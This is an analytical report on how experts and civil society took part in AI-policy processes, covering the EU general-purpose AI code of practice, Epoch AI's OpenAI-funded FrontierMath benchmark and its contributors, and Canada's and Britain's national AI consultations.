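The first draft drew 354 written submissions and the second 336, a fall of 5%. Some of the 336 may have come from people who had skipped the first round, so the number of people who stopped contributing may be larger than the fall in submissions. The share of participants who wrote in is also uncertain. The 354 submissions equal about 35% of the attendance at the kick-off, but many attendees represented the same organisation. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 organisations. If none sent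 more than one submission, almost 90% of them responded to the first draft.

### Who could speak to the chairs

The Commission planned for participants to comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025, describes meetings in which most people could do little more than listen. The investigators interviewed insiders, some of them anonymously, and analysed confidential lobby papers. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence. The participants quoted by name come from civil society, think tanks and a writers' association, and no chair is quoted. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what taking part was like for these groups, but weaker evidence of how the chairs reached their decisions.

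Participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. People could not unmute themselves and there was no chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes the deadline passed before they had seen the document under discussion. Some limit was unavoidable with hundreds of people in an online meeting. Voting is a reasonable way to choose questions, but it favours common concerns over a specialist's point that few others understand.

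Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

The AI Office also invited the companies that develop the models to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, because the code was mainly addressed to them. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) promised that the AI Office would share high-level minutes with all participants. Sources told the investigators that this never happened.

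Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one on March 24, 2025, during the last drafting round. The companies' fourth workshop was scheduled for the same week. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers in the working groups, but a company that meets the chairs in a small workshop depends far less on numbers in the large meetings. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical commentary, adds that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the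 text.

The investigation also covered the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, which the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award in late 2024, and Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. According to the investigators' sources, the three organisations reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Participants therefore could not be sure that a chair had read their comments.

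No evidence has emerged that the summaries were slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions by the time of publication, and Wavestone cited its customers' right to privacy. When the chairs released the third draft seven weeks earlier, they had described themselves as independent experts with no financial interests in the outcome, and said they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

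Civil society groups disagreed about how fair the process was. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some accused the organisers of favouring US technology companies, while others praised the drafting as inclusive but found it hard to keep up with the speed and technical detail.

### How the chairs answered comments

Participants got more feedback than OpenAI's red teamers or the testers in Arlington. In the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) added a note under most measures in the safety section to explain what had changed since the second draft and often why. For example, they extended the period for which companies keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36 because commenters had found 12 too short. They also restored the name "loss of control" for one category of risk because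 people had found it clearer than "loss of human oversight".

Some notes explained how the chairs had handled conflicting requests. For example, several small companies and civil society groups wanted the code to refer to the EU's whistleblower law, while others feared that paraphrasing the law would create legal confusion. The chairs kept the reference but moved it to an explanatory passage that contained no commitments.

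The notes mostly refer to "stakeholders", without names or numbers, so contributors could not trace the effect of their own comments, just as OpenAI's testers could not trace theirs from a system card. Still, the chairs gave hundreds of people a written explanation within two months of the comment deadline, which suggests that feedback on this scale is feasible.

The chairs also explained the decision that angered civil society most. The third draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of an advanced model would have to assess. The chairs wrote that they considered the removed risks serious, but that other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better. Contributors who objected received an explanation but had no influence over the decision. If an explanation were enough to keep contributors, this one should have helped.

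### One group leaves, others protest

Reporters Without Borders announced its withdrawal from the negotiations on the code on April 2, 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* quotes its two reasons as "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the code contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) also quotes him as saying, "We have not been heard". Bruttin added in French that the organisation would not play the "useful idiots", presumably meaning that staying would lend its name to a text it could not change.

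The third draft mentioned false content and risks to democratic processes, but only among the risks that companies might consider. One of the four compulsory categories, harmful manipulation, could arguably cover some disinformation campaigns. It would not cover a chatbot that gets the news wrong, a concern that Reporters Without Borders had raised.

Both of the organisation's reasons for leaving concern influence, rather than pay, legal risk or workload. However, it could protest by leaving without giving up any scheduled chance to comment, because the deadline had passed three days earlier and the chairs were finishing the text in private.

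A day before the withdrawal, BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, published a very different assessment, *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). BEUC welcomed the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" throughout and thanked them for the March workshop. But it found significant shortcomings in the draft's treatment of systemic risks and transparency, and acknowledged limited scope for substantial changes at that stage. BEUC and Reporters Without Borders thus disagreed more about the process than about the draft.

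The human rights organisation WITNESS, which works on deepfakes and the authenticity of video, also stayed. In March WITNESS (2025) criticised the third draft for weakening safeguards "to no clear purpose".

Sixteen organisations and individuals signed a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), but not Reporters Without Borders. They acknowledged the chairs' efforts but feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign it.

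An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying in the process would let the organisers claim the group's approval, but leaving might lower the minimum standards even further.

### What happened to fundamental-rights risks

The dispute over fundamental rights is a rough test of whether outside experts achieved more by staying than by leaving, because the demand was specific and the code's wording changed between versions.

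| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Other fundamental-rights risks, such as privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks | Additional risks for consideration |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must consider fundamental-rights risks, then decide whether they are systemic | The same |

The legal argument was about the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small model can also reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to advanced models. The chairs narrowed their main list to risks they thought met the definition: cyberattacks, weapons of mass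 destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this interpretation was too narrow. The definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and an explanatory passage in the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The people who had negotiated the Act agreed, and in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent on March 25, they called risks to fundamental rights and democracy part of the law's foundations. According to De La Feld, the signatories included Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations for the member states. They stressed that they had never meant these assessments to be voluntary.

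According to the joint letter, the third draft would also have limited independent assessors to examining the risks that the company had identified. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, it would not have to ask any outsider to check for it. The decision about the list of risks would therefore have determined what experts on discrimination could contribute later.

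Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to be moved to the optional list, using identical wording in separate lobby papers to EU member states. The papers are the investigation's best evidence because they are the companies' own words. They show that the companies coordinated and then got what they wanted, but not that the chairs made the change because of the lobbying, since the chairs could have reached the same conclusion from the Act's definition.

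The final text partly reversed the change. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must first list possible risks of several types, including risks to fundamental rights and to society, and then determine which are systemic. A company can no longer leave privacy off the list, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to privacy. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code still names only four risks as compulsory.

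In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS called the final code "more balanced" than the earlier drafts and welcomed its clearer approach to systemic risk. It regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation and still believed that the organisers had put companies' interests first. Benifei, who had signed the negotiators' letter, also welcomed the final code as a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

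The groups that stayed therefore got part of what they had asked for, but this can't be credited to their staying. Both the groups that stayed and those that left had made their complaints by early April, and the chairs then rewrote the text in private. The negotiators' letter may well have mattered more than anything civil society wrote, since its signatories could speak with authority about what the law meant. The withdrawal may also have helped, because it drew attention to the same problem. Reporters Without Borders got the same final text as everyone else, which restored risks to democratic processes to the list that companies have to consider.

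Copyright holders had a similarly mixed result. The third draft required companies only to make their "best efforts" to respect certain machine-readable signals that authors use to opt their work out of training. Gilbert + Tobin note that the final version requires compliance. But the European Federation of Journalists was dismayed by a separate template for disclosing training data, which the Commission had developed alongside the code. Companies would have to reveal only the top 10% of the web domains they had scraped. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association, which had campaigned with the federation for full transparency, said the Commission had "finally caved in to the big tech companies".

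Companies could threaten to leave much more effectively than charities could. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission loses some legitimacy when a charity leaves, but a voluntary code fails if no major developer signs it. The companies' leverage had a limit, since the Commission could impose common rules if it judged the code inadequate.

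### Workload and the next code

The Commission soon needed comments on another code, this time on marking and labelling AI-generated content. An organisation that followed both codes, as well as the training-data template, got at least seven requests for written comments between July 2024 and spring 2026:

- the original consultation;
- three drafts of the first code;
- the template, with comments due on January 31, 2025, 16 days after those on the second draft;
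- two drafts of the second code.

Five of the seven fell due in 2025 or 2026. This count is a minimum for anyone working on EU AI policy, because it leaves out everything else the Commission asked about, the meetings, and the campaign over the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026.

A large company could easily handle seven requests in under two years, but many of the civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the entire first code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An anonymous employee of a nonprofit said that big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Longer deadlines, documents that arrived when promised, and meetings held before comments were due would have been fairly simple remedies for overload. They would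 not have satisfied Reporters Without Borders, which objected to how little influence it had.

WITNESS did contribute again. Its *Privacy-First Transparency* responded to the first draft of the labelling code in February 2026, and WITNESS later called for its preferred transparency standards to be strengthened in the text. It had criticised the closed-door meetings with industry during the first code, so dissatisfaction with the process did not stop it from taking part. But it had also seen the first code improve. Its work centres on deepfakes, so it would probably have commented on a labelling code however the Commission had treated it the year before.

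Two signatories of the joint letter, ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also remained active on EU AI law. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), they joined other groups in urging lawmakers to reject the Omnibus. But publicly opposing a proposal differs from helping to draft one, and a group that has concluded that consultations are futile might well spend more time campaigning.

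Civil society organisations were still taking part in 2026. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* describes workshops that year at which they and academics again argued for stronger safeguards, while companies raised concerns about costs. It does not name the groups, so readers cannot tell from it whether BEUC returned, or whether Reporters Without Borders reconsidered now that the main subject was false and manipulated content.

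The AI Office could calculate a retention rate by comparing its participant lists for the two codes, leaving out people with no reason to join the second, such as experts on biological weapons. The most useful comparison would be among groups that work on deepfakes and disinformation. Some of these groups may have had suggestions rejected with an explanation. If they returned as often as groups whose suggestions changed the text, that would suggest that contributors accept rejection when they are told the reason.

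## The FrontierMath benchmark and its undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for measuring what AI models can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, paid mathematicians to write several hundred hard problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in advance. Many of the mathematicians learned only after finishing that OpenAI had paid for the work, owned the problems and could see the solutions.

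The groups that commented on the EU's code of practice knew who would use their comments, but FrontierMath's contributors worked for one organisation and later found that another had the results. Their case therefore gives some evidence of whether contributors care who benefits from their work.

### Writing problems for a secret test

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* says contributors were paid around $300 to $1,000 for problems. Olli Jaerviniemi, who wrote one of the five problems that Epoch first made public, spent 20 to 30 hours trying variations, running into dead ends, checking his answer and making it hard to guess. If those rates were per problem and applied to his, he earned between $10 and $50 an hour, while OpenAI's GPT-4 testers typically got about $100 an hour.

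Contributors signed NDAs, as OpenAI's red teamers did. Epoch also told them not to email one another about the problems or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf, an editor for scientific papers. These precautions were meant to keep the problems out of training data, so contributors had good reason to assume that AI companies wouldn't get copies.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2% of it. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement before the announcement, but got it only shortly before December 20, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of 25%. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI's support. The fifth, posted on December 20, thanked OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", as bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noted in a summary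 of the affair. That version didn't mention ownership or access to the solutions.

Epoch seems not to have written to its contributors at that point either. In mid-January 2025 someone complained about this in an online post. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Within days, Epoch AI published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

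According to that statement, the contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without permission, but Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only some of them. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many contributors never heard that a company was involved.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not study them in the same way.

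As one exception, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 holdout problems without the solutions, so that Epoch could check OpenAI's scores independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, acknowledged in January that this holdout set did not exist yet. He believed the o3 result was genuine but couldn't vouch for it.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the holdout a sham because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same, or pay the original authors for their answers. He is right that withholding the solutions can't prevent deliberate cheating, but it still protects against carelessness, such as someone adding the whole file to a training set, which is probably the more likely way for a benchmark to be compromised. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3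 independently. Epoch has at least kept testing OpenAI's other models. By April 2025 Glazer had found that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*.

OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, who worked there, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". By his account, quoted by bruce, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after freezing the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

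One contributor wrote that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders could hardly check it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. A ban on training would also still let a company test dozens of experimental models on the problems and keep whichever design scores best. McAleese denied that OpenAI had done this for o1 and o3, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Someone who wrote problems to give the public early warning of powerful AI could reasonably object to helping a developer build it sooner.

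### Six mathematicians

In January 2025, Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most of them, she wrote, were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

"Most" of the six mathematicians in Hong's post means at least four. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, so four would be under 7% of them. Hong's post didn't name the six, give the questions she asked or explain how she chose them. She was openly critical of the arrangement, and people who shared her view may have been more willing to talk to her. Being unsure is also much weaker than saying no, and all six were thinking back on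 work they had already finished.

The first half of her report is much better supported than the second, because Epoch AI admitted that many contributors had not known the details. It is unknown how many minded. Nobody appears to have surveyed the other 54 or more, although Epoch promised to contact contributors individually about their concerns and must have heard from some of them.

The secrecy may also have affected the pay contributors accepted. People often accept less from a nonprofit than they would charge a large company, and $10 to $50 an hour is not much for a research mathematician. Even contributors with no objection to OpenAI might have asked for more if they had known it was the funder.

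### Recruiting for Tier 4

Epoch had a good opportunity to learn whether disclosing its funder would make contributors harder to recruit, because OpenAI had already commissioned another set of problems. FrontierMath's first three tiers ranged from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 would contain research-level problems, which far fewer people can write.

This time Epoch AI promised that all contributors would have access to information about funding and data access before they took part. It then held a symposium in Berkeley on May 17 and 18, 2025. On the event's website, it told prospective participants that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath and had access to the problems "for evaluations", apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI did not mention training there, or say whether OpenAI would see the statements of the held-out problems, as earlier agreed.

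Mathematicians still came to the symposium. Live Science counted 30, and Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five professors as judges, including Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society. Epoch had its 50 problems by July 1.

But Epoch had trouble recruiting mathematicians, according to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025). It first offered money for problems of a particular type, but many mathematicians didn't know who was writing to them and dismissed the offer as not credible, or weren't interested in the money. Epoch came up with the symposium to speed things up. It advertised on social media, emailed people directly and sometimes interviewed them. Participants received travel and lodging and a $1,500 stipend, and signed an NDA that covered only the problems.

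Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California who wrote the account with help from five colleagues, does not name OpenAI's role as a reason for these refusals. Mathematicians were already discussing the offers at a conference in Seattle in early January, before the dispute over disclosure began, so anger about it can't explain the poor response at that stage. But Asok also writes that many mathematicians had justified concerns about lending legitimacy to corporate technology projects. People with strong objections probably did not apply, and he describes those who attended as a thin cross-section of the profession, self-selected for their interest in AI.

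Pay had also risen. Live Science reports a payment of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. First-round contributors had reportedly earned at most a seventh of that per problem. The group found only ten such problems over the weekend, so many of the 50 probably came from people who had accepted the earlier offers of money.

The quality of the problems does not show a clear effect either. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark after an AI-assisted review had found far more errors than expected of problems vetted by experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

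| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Tier 4 had slightly fewer faulty problems than the easier tiers, but Epoch removed 14% of Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the easier ones. These figures are too mixed to show whether authors became careless because they resented OpenAI, or more careful because they were better paid. Research-level problems are also harder to check.

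### Open Problems and the Erdős benchmark

For its next project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch changed the benchmark's design as well as the disclosure. The project started as a pilot of 14 problems and consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no known solutions to leak. Contributors write a verifier, a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution works, and Epoch pays them according to how much work this takes.

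The charity Schmidt Sciences gave a grant for the project, and Epoch AI owns the result. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch commits to selling any company access to the verifiers on the same terms, which rules out the exclusive arrangement OpenAI had before. A buyer whose model solves a problem must notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and the three share the right to publish. Contributors can still work on their own problems.

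These terms gave contributors feedback and a chance of academic credit. Will Brian had proposed a conjecture from his 2019 paper with Paul Larson, which the two had repeatedly failed to prove. When AI solved it, Brian commented on the result and planned to write it up for publication, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's red teamers rarely learn so directly what became of their work.

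Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* stated in July 2026 that OpenAI was the only company to have bought access to the verifiers. The proceeds help to pay for the benchmark, whose main cost is the mathematicians' compensation. Someone who refuses on principle to do work that OpenAI helps to fund would therefore have no more reason to join this project than the previous one.

Epoch discloses all this on the project's own pages. In its call for contributors on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, Epoch offers a "compensated contract" and sets out the criteria for a good problem, but names neither Schmidt Sciences nor OpenAI. Contributors can still look up the funding before they sign, which satisfies the wording of Epoch's January 2025 promise. It is not publicly known whether Epoch also raises the funding with each contributor.

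By the end of July 2026 the benchmark had grown to 50 problems. The mathematicians Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik served on its editorial board. Bloom then worked with Epoch again on a benchmark announced in September, for which he chose 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from the 652 still open on Bloom's website. He had previously criticised using the site's problems to measure AI because they vary so much in difficulty and importance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents the selection as a way round this objection.

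Bloom is a clear example of an expert who came back, but he did so after a project whose funding was public. His case doesn't show whether the people Epoch hadn't told who funded FrontierMath would come back too.

### Repaired trust, or better terms

Tier 4 offers the best comparison, because OpenAI was still paying and still had most of the solutions. Epoch filled the set within about five months of apologising, when the arrangement was already public. It should have struggled to do so if mathematicians had found the arrangement itself intolerable. On this reading, contributors had objected mainly to being misled, and disclosure was enough to keep mathematicians contributing.

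For Tier 4, Epoch raised the pay several times over and added a weekend with colleagues. Either could have made up for some lingering distrust. Tier 4 also needed only a sixth as many problems, so Epoch could have lost most of its first group and still finished. No published figure shows how many of the 60 or more original authors Epoch invited to write for Tier 4, or how many did.

Pay alone doesn't explain the response very well. Asok describes mathematicians who ignored offers of money and then came to a symposium, and Jaerviniemi worked his 20 to 30 hours at the old rates. Interest in the work probably mattered a lot. In his comments for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt hopes that Open Problems will chiefly yield "some interesting math", though a board member would be unlikely to dwell on fees or misgivings on the organiser's website.

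Disclosure may also have changed who took part without repairing anybody's trust. People who object to OpenAI can now decline at the start, so Epoch gets a full set of problems from those who don't mind, with few complaints. That is much fairer to contributors than what happened in 2024, but the experts who stay away will tend to be those most suspicious of AI companies. Such people can be useful to a benchmark's organisers because they are more likely to ask who holds the answers.

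Epoch could test these explanations with little extra effort the next time it recruits. It could offer everyone the same fee and full information, then compare the acceptance rates of the original authors and of similar mathematicians who have never worked for it. If the original authors accepted much less often, the secrecy of 2024 would be a likely reason, although some of them may have run out of good problems.

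## Two national consultations: Canada's AI strategy and British copyright law

Canada and Britain each received a little over 11,000 responses to a national consultation on AI policy. With that many responses, a government can lose several hundred experts without noticing, because the total hardly changes. Canada used AI models to sort the responses and published a summary three months later. British officials read every response themselves and took almost thirteen months to publish their full report.

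### Canada's 30-day sprint

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry responsible for industry, consulted the public on a new national AI strategy from October 1 to 31, 2025. Its online survey had 26 questions under eight headings. ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports over 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers, the most in the ministry's history. Respondents gave fewer than six answers each on average. About 83% replied as individuals. About 13% (roughly 1,500 people) identified as academics or researchers, and 2% as privacy advocates or legal professionals.

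Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a 28-member task force from universities, companies, think tanks and nonprofits. *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, by the law professor Teresa Scassa, recounts that the members were initially supposed to consult their peers and report within about the same month. Their reports came out only in February, but the government did not extend the deadline for the public. Scassa points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The task force had no Black members until a group of Black scholars complained to the minister and the prime minister. The government then hurriedly added a law student.

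Critics thought the survey itself favoured business. Seven of the 26 questions were about commercialising AI and helping Canadian AI companies grow, and three were about safety and public trust. One question asked what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium".

### The groups that refused

Over 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter declining to take part, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The signatories included Amnesty International's two Canadian sections, the writers' group PEN Canada, dozens of professors, and Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group at the University of Toronto. They asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, rewrite the survey and appoint a more representative task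 force. ISED instead published its summary on February 2, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

The signatories wrote that human rights experts had engaged in good faith with an earlier consultation on an AI regulation bill that never became law. They said these experts had found that consultation similarly flawed and "have had enough". This is unusually direct evidence that a bad experience can stop experts from contributing to the next consultation. However, it comes from a campaign letter, and the signatories also objected to the new consultation itself.

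Both kinds of consultation fatigue were involved. The letter described the outcome as already decided, which is a complaint about futility. But Cynthia Khoo, a Citizen Lab lawyer who signed it, later told ministers that these experts had stayed out partly "due to lack of capacity". With more time, some of them might have taken part even if they expected to be ignored.

The groups opened their own People's Consultation on AI in January 2026. ICLMG's launch statement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, also objected to the use of AI to assess responses to the official survey. Participants could choose from guides for different levels of knowledge, or hold a local discussion and send in the results. The consultation ran until March 23, seven weeks past the deadline the groups had asked the government for.

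The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). PACC-CCAP, a privacy organisation that signed the letter, had reported that more than half of the signatories were committed to taking part, which would be over 80 if there were 160 signatories at that point. Joint submissions may explain some of the gap, but non-signatories also took part. It is a lot to ask people to write a careful submission, unpaid, for a process the government never requested.

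Twelve submissions came from local discussions. Marita (2026), who took part in one of these, looked through some of the rest and found that many raised similar issues, such as regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment. Others were more specific. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, for example, wanted compulsory equity and human rights assessments for public sector AI systems. The official summary had already mentioned that government bodies writing to ISED had called for human rights assessments. The boycott therefore didn't keep the subject out of the official record, though it probably kept out detail about the people most affected.

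Khoo emailed the submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on March 30 and asked them to acknowledge receipt if possible. None of them seems to have replied publicly. When a technology news site asked Solomon's office about the official consultation that spring, a spokesperson said the government was continuing to strengthen engagement with underrepresented groups.

At least one group that signed the refusal has since returned. OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group, sent recommendations to ISED's next AI consultation, which ran for two months and came with a discussion paper (ISED, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026). It may have returned because it had twice as long to respond, because the subject was narrower and closer to its work, or because commenting on such plans is a large part of what it does. Its return doesn't mean the old complaints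 were settled. In another open letter in October 2026, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, AI by All asked for permanent seats for civil society on a new council that advises the prime minister.

### How AI sorted the Canadian answers

ISED used a commercial survey tool and four language models, from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them by question, theme, subtheme and whether they were positive or negative. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and required the system to put at least 90% of answers in the right category. ISED analysed the task force's reports in the same way.

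The models also wrote part of the summary. ISED paraphrased some of this text and copied the rest directly. ISED explains this twice in a row in almost the same words, so the human checkers evidently missed the repetition.

At 90% accuracy, up to 6,460 of the 64,600 answers could be in the wrong category. These errors hardly matter for a theme that thousands of people raised, but they can hide a rare one. Suppose ten answers describe an unusual security flaw, and the models wrongly add one in every thousand of the other answers to the same category. The category would then contain about 65 irrelevant answers and at most ten relevant ones. A reviewer who looked at a few of them might well dismiss the category as noise.

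Even if every response were sorted perfectly, a summary that reports only what many people said would still leave out the ten answers. ISED was aware of this problem and consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED does not say which opinions this search found. The method may also work best for points that somebody on the task force had already made, and critics complained that the task force lacked human rights experts.

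The summary left out some expert contributions. ISED received close to 300 policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not follow the survey. It summarised those from businesses, government bodies and nongovernmental organisations, but not those from academics or private individuals. Yet an academic may write a full paper because the survey questions don't fit, and such papers probably contain the most specialised points.

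The task force's reports offer a better check on what the summary lost, because the government published all 32. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared them with ISED's account. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that the summary turned this disagreement into general agreement that trust matters, and that it also softened criticism of the government. Several experts had blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding Canada back, and some thought grants were shielding companies from the market.

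Geist, who is also a law professor, had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the reports for him, so he was partly comparing one machine summary with another. He is also slightly unfair to ISED, which did mention outdated government IT and "risk-averse purchasing". But the main criticism holds up, because readers of the summary learn that experts wanted procurement reform but not that some wanted it in place of grants. The models may not have caused this omission. As Scassa notes, people put a favourable spin on things all the time, and officials may have preferred a smoother text.

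The summary also gives no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched the published answers for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. These figures measure vocabulary more than opinion, since someone who writes that privacy fears are exaggerated has still mentioned privacy. But they suggest that ISED could easily have published rough counts. Solomon's office did not tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses.

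In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a place when thousands of people respond, but objects that ISED did not disclose its prompts, its thresholds or how staff checked the results. Respondents also could not opt out of having AI process their answers. ISED does deserve credit for publishing the raw answers without names and for saying that it used AI. Without that disclosure, most of these criticisms would have been impossible. Scassa suspects that officials have already used generative AI to process responses to other government consultations, probably without disclosing it.

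### Britain's question about copyright

From December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025, the British government consulted the public on whether AI developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted books, music and pictures. It set out four options and said it preferred option 3, which would let developers use any work they had lawful access to unless its owner had opted out.

After the copyright consultation closed, the UK government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. About 80 intellectual property officials did so, noting the themes in each answer and whether it was positive or negative, with checks for consistency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the first figures, which covered only online survey responses. The UK government's *Report on Copyright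 and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the total at 11,520 responses and added the preferences of people who replied by email.

| Option | Online only, December 2025 | With emails, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow training without permission | 0.5% | "Very low", no figure |
| 3. Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% | 3% |

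DSIT had written in December that the emails generally reflected the same views. The recount suggests they were more evenly divided. If the online figures stayed the same, roughly 400 to 450 of the 1,410 emails supported option 1 and about as many supported option 0. The split makes little difference to the government's preferred option, which both groups rejected. Many supporters of option 1 were also content with copyright law itself and mainly wanted AI companies to disclose what they had trained on.

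Over 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total according to DSIT, were based on campaigners' templates. Even if we remove a full third of the responses and assume that all of them supported option 1, support for it among the rest would still be over 70%.

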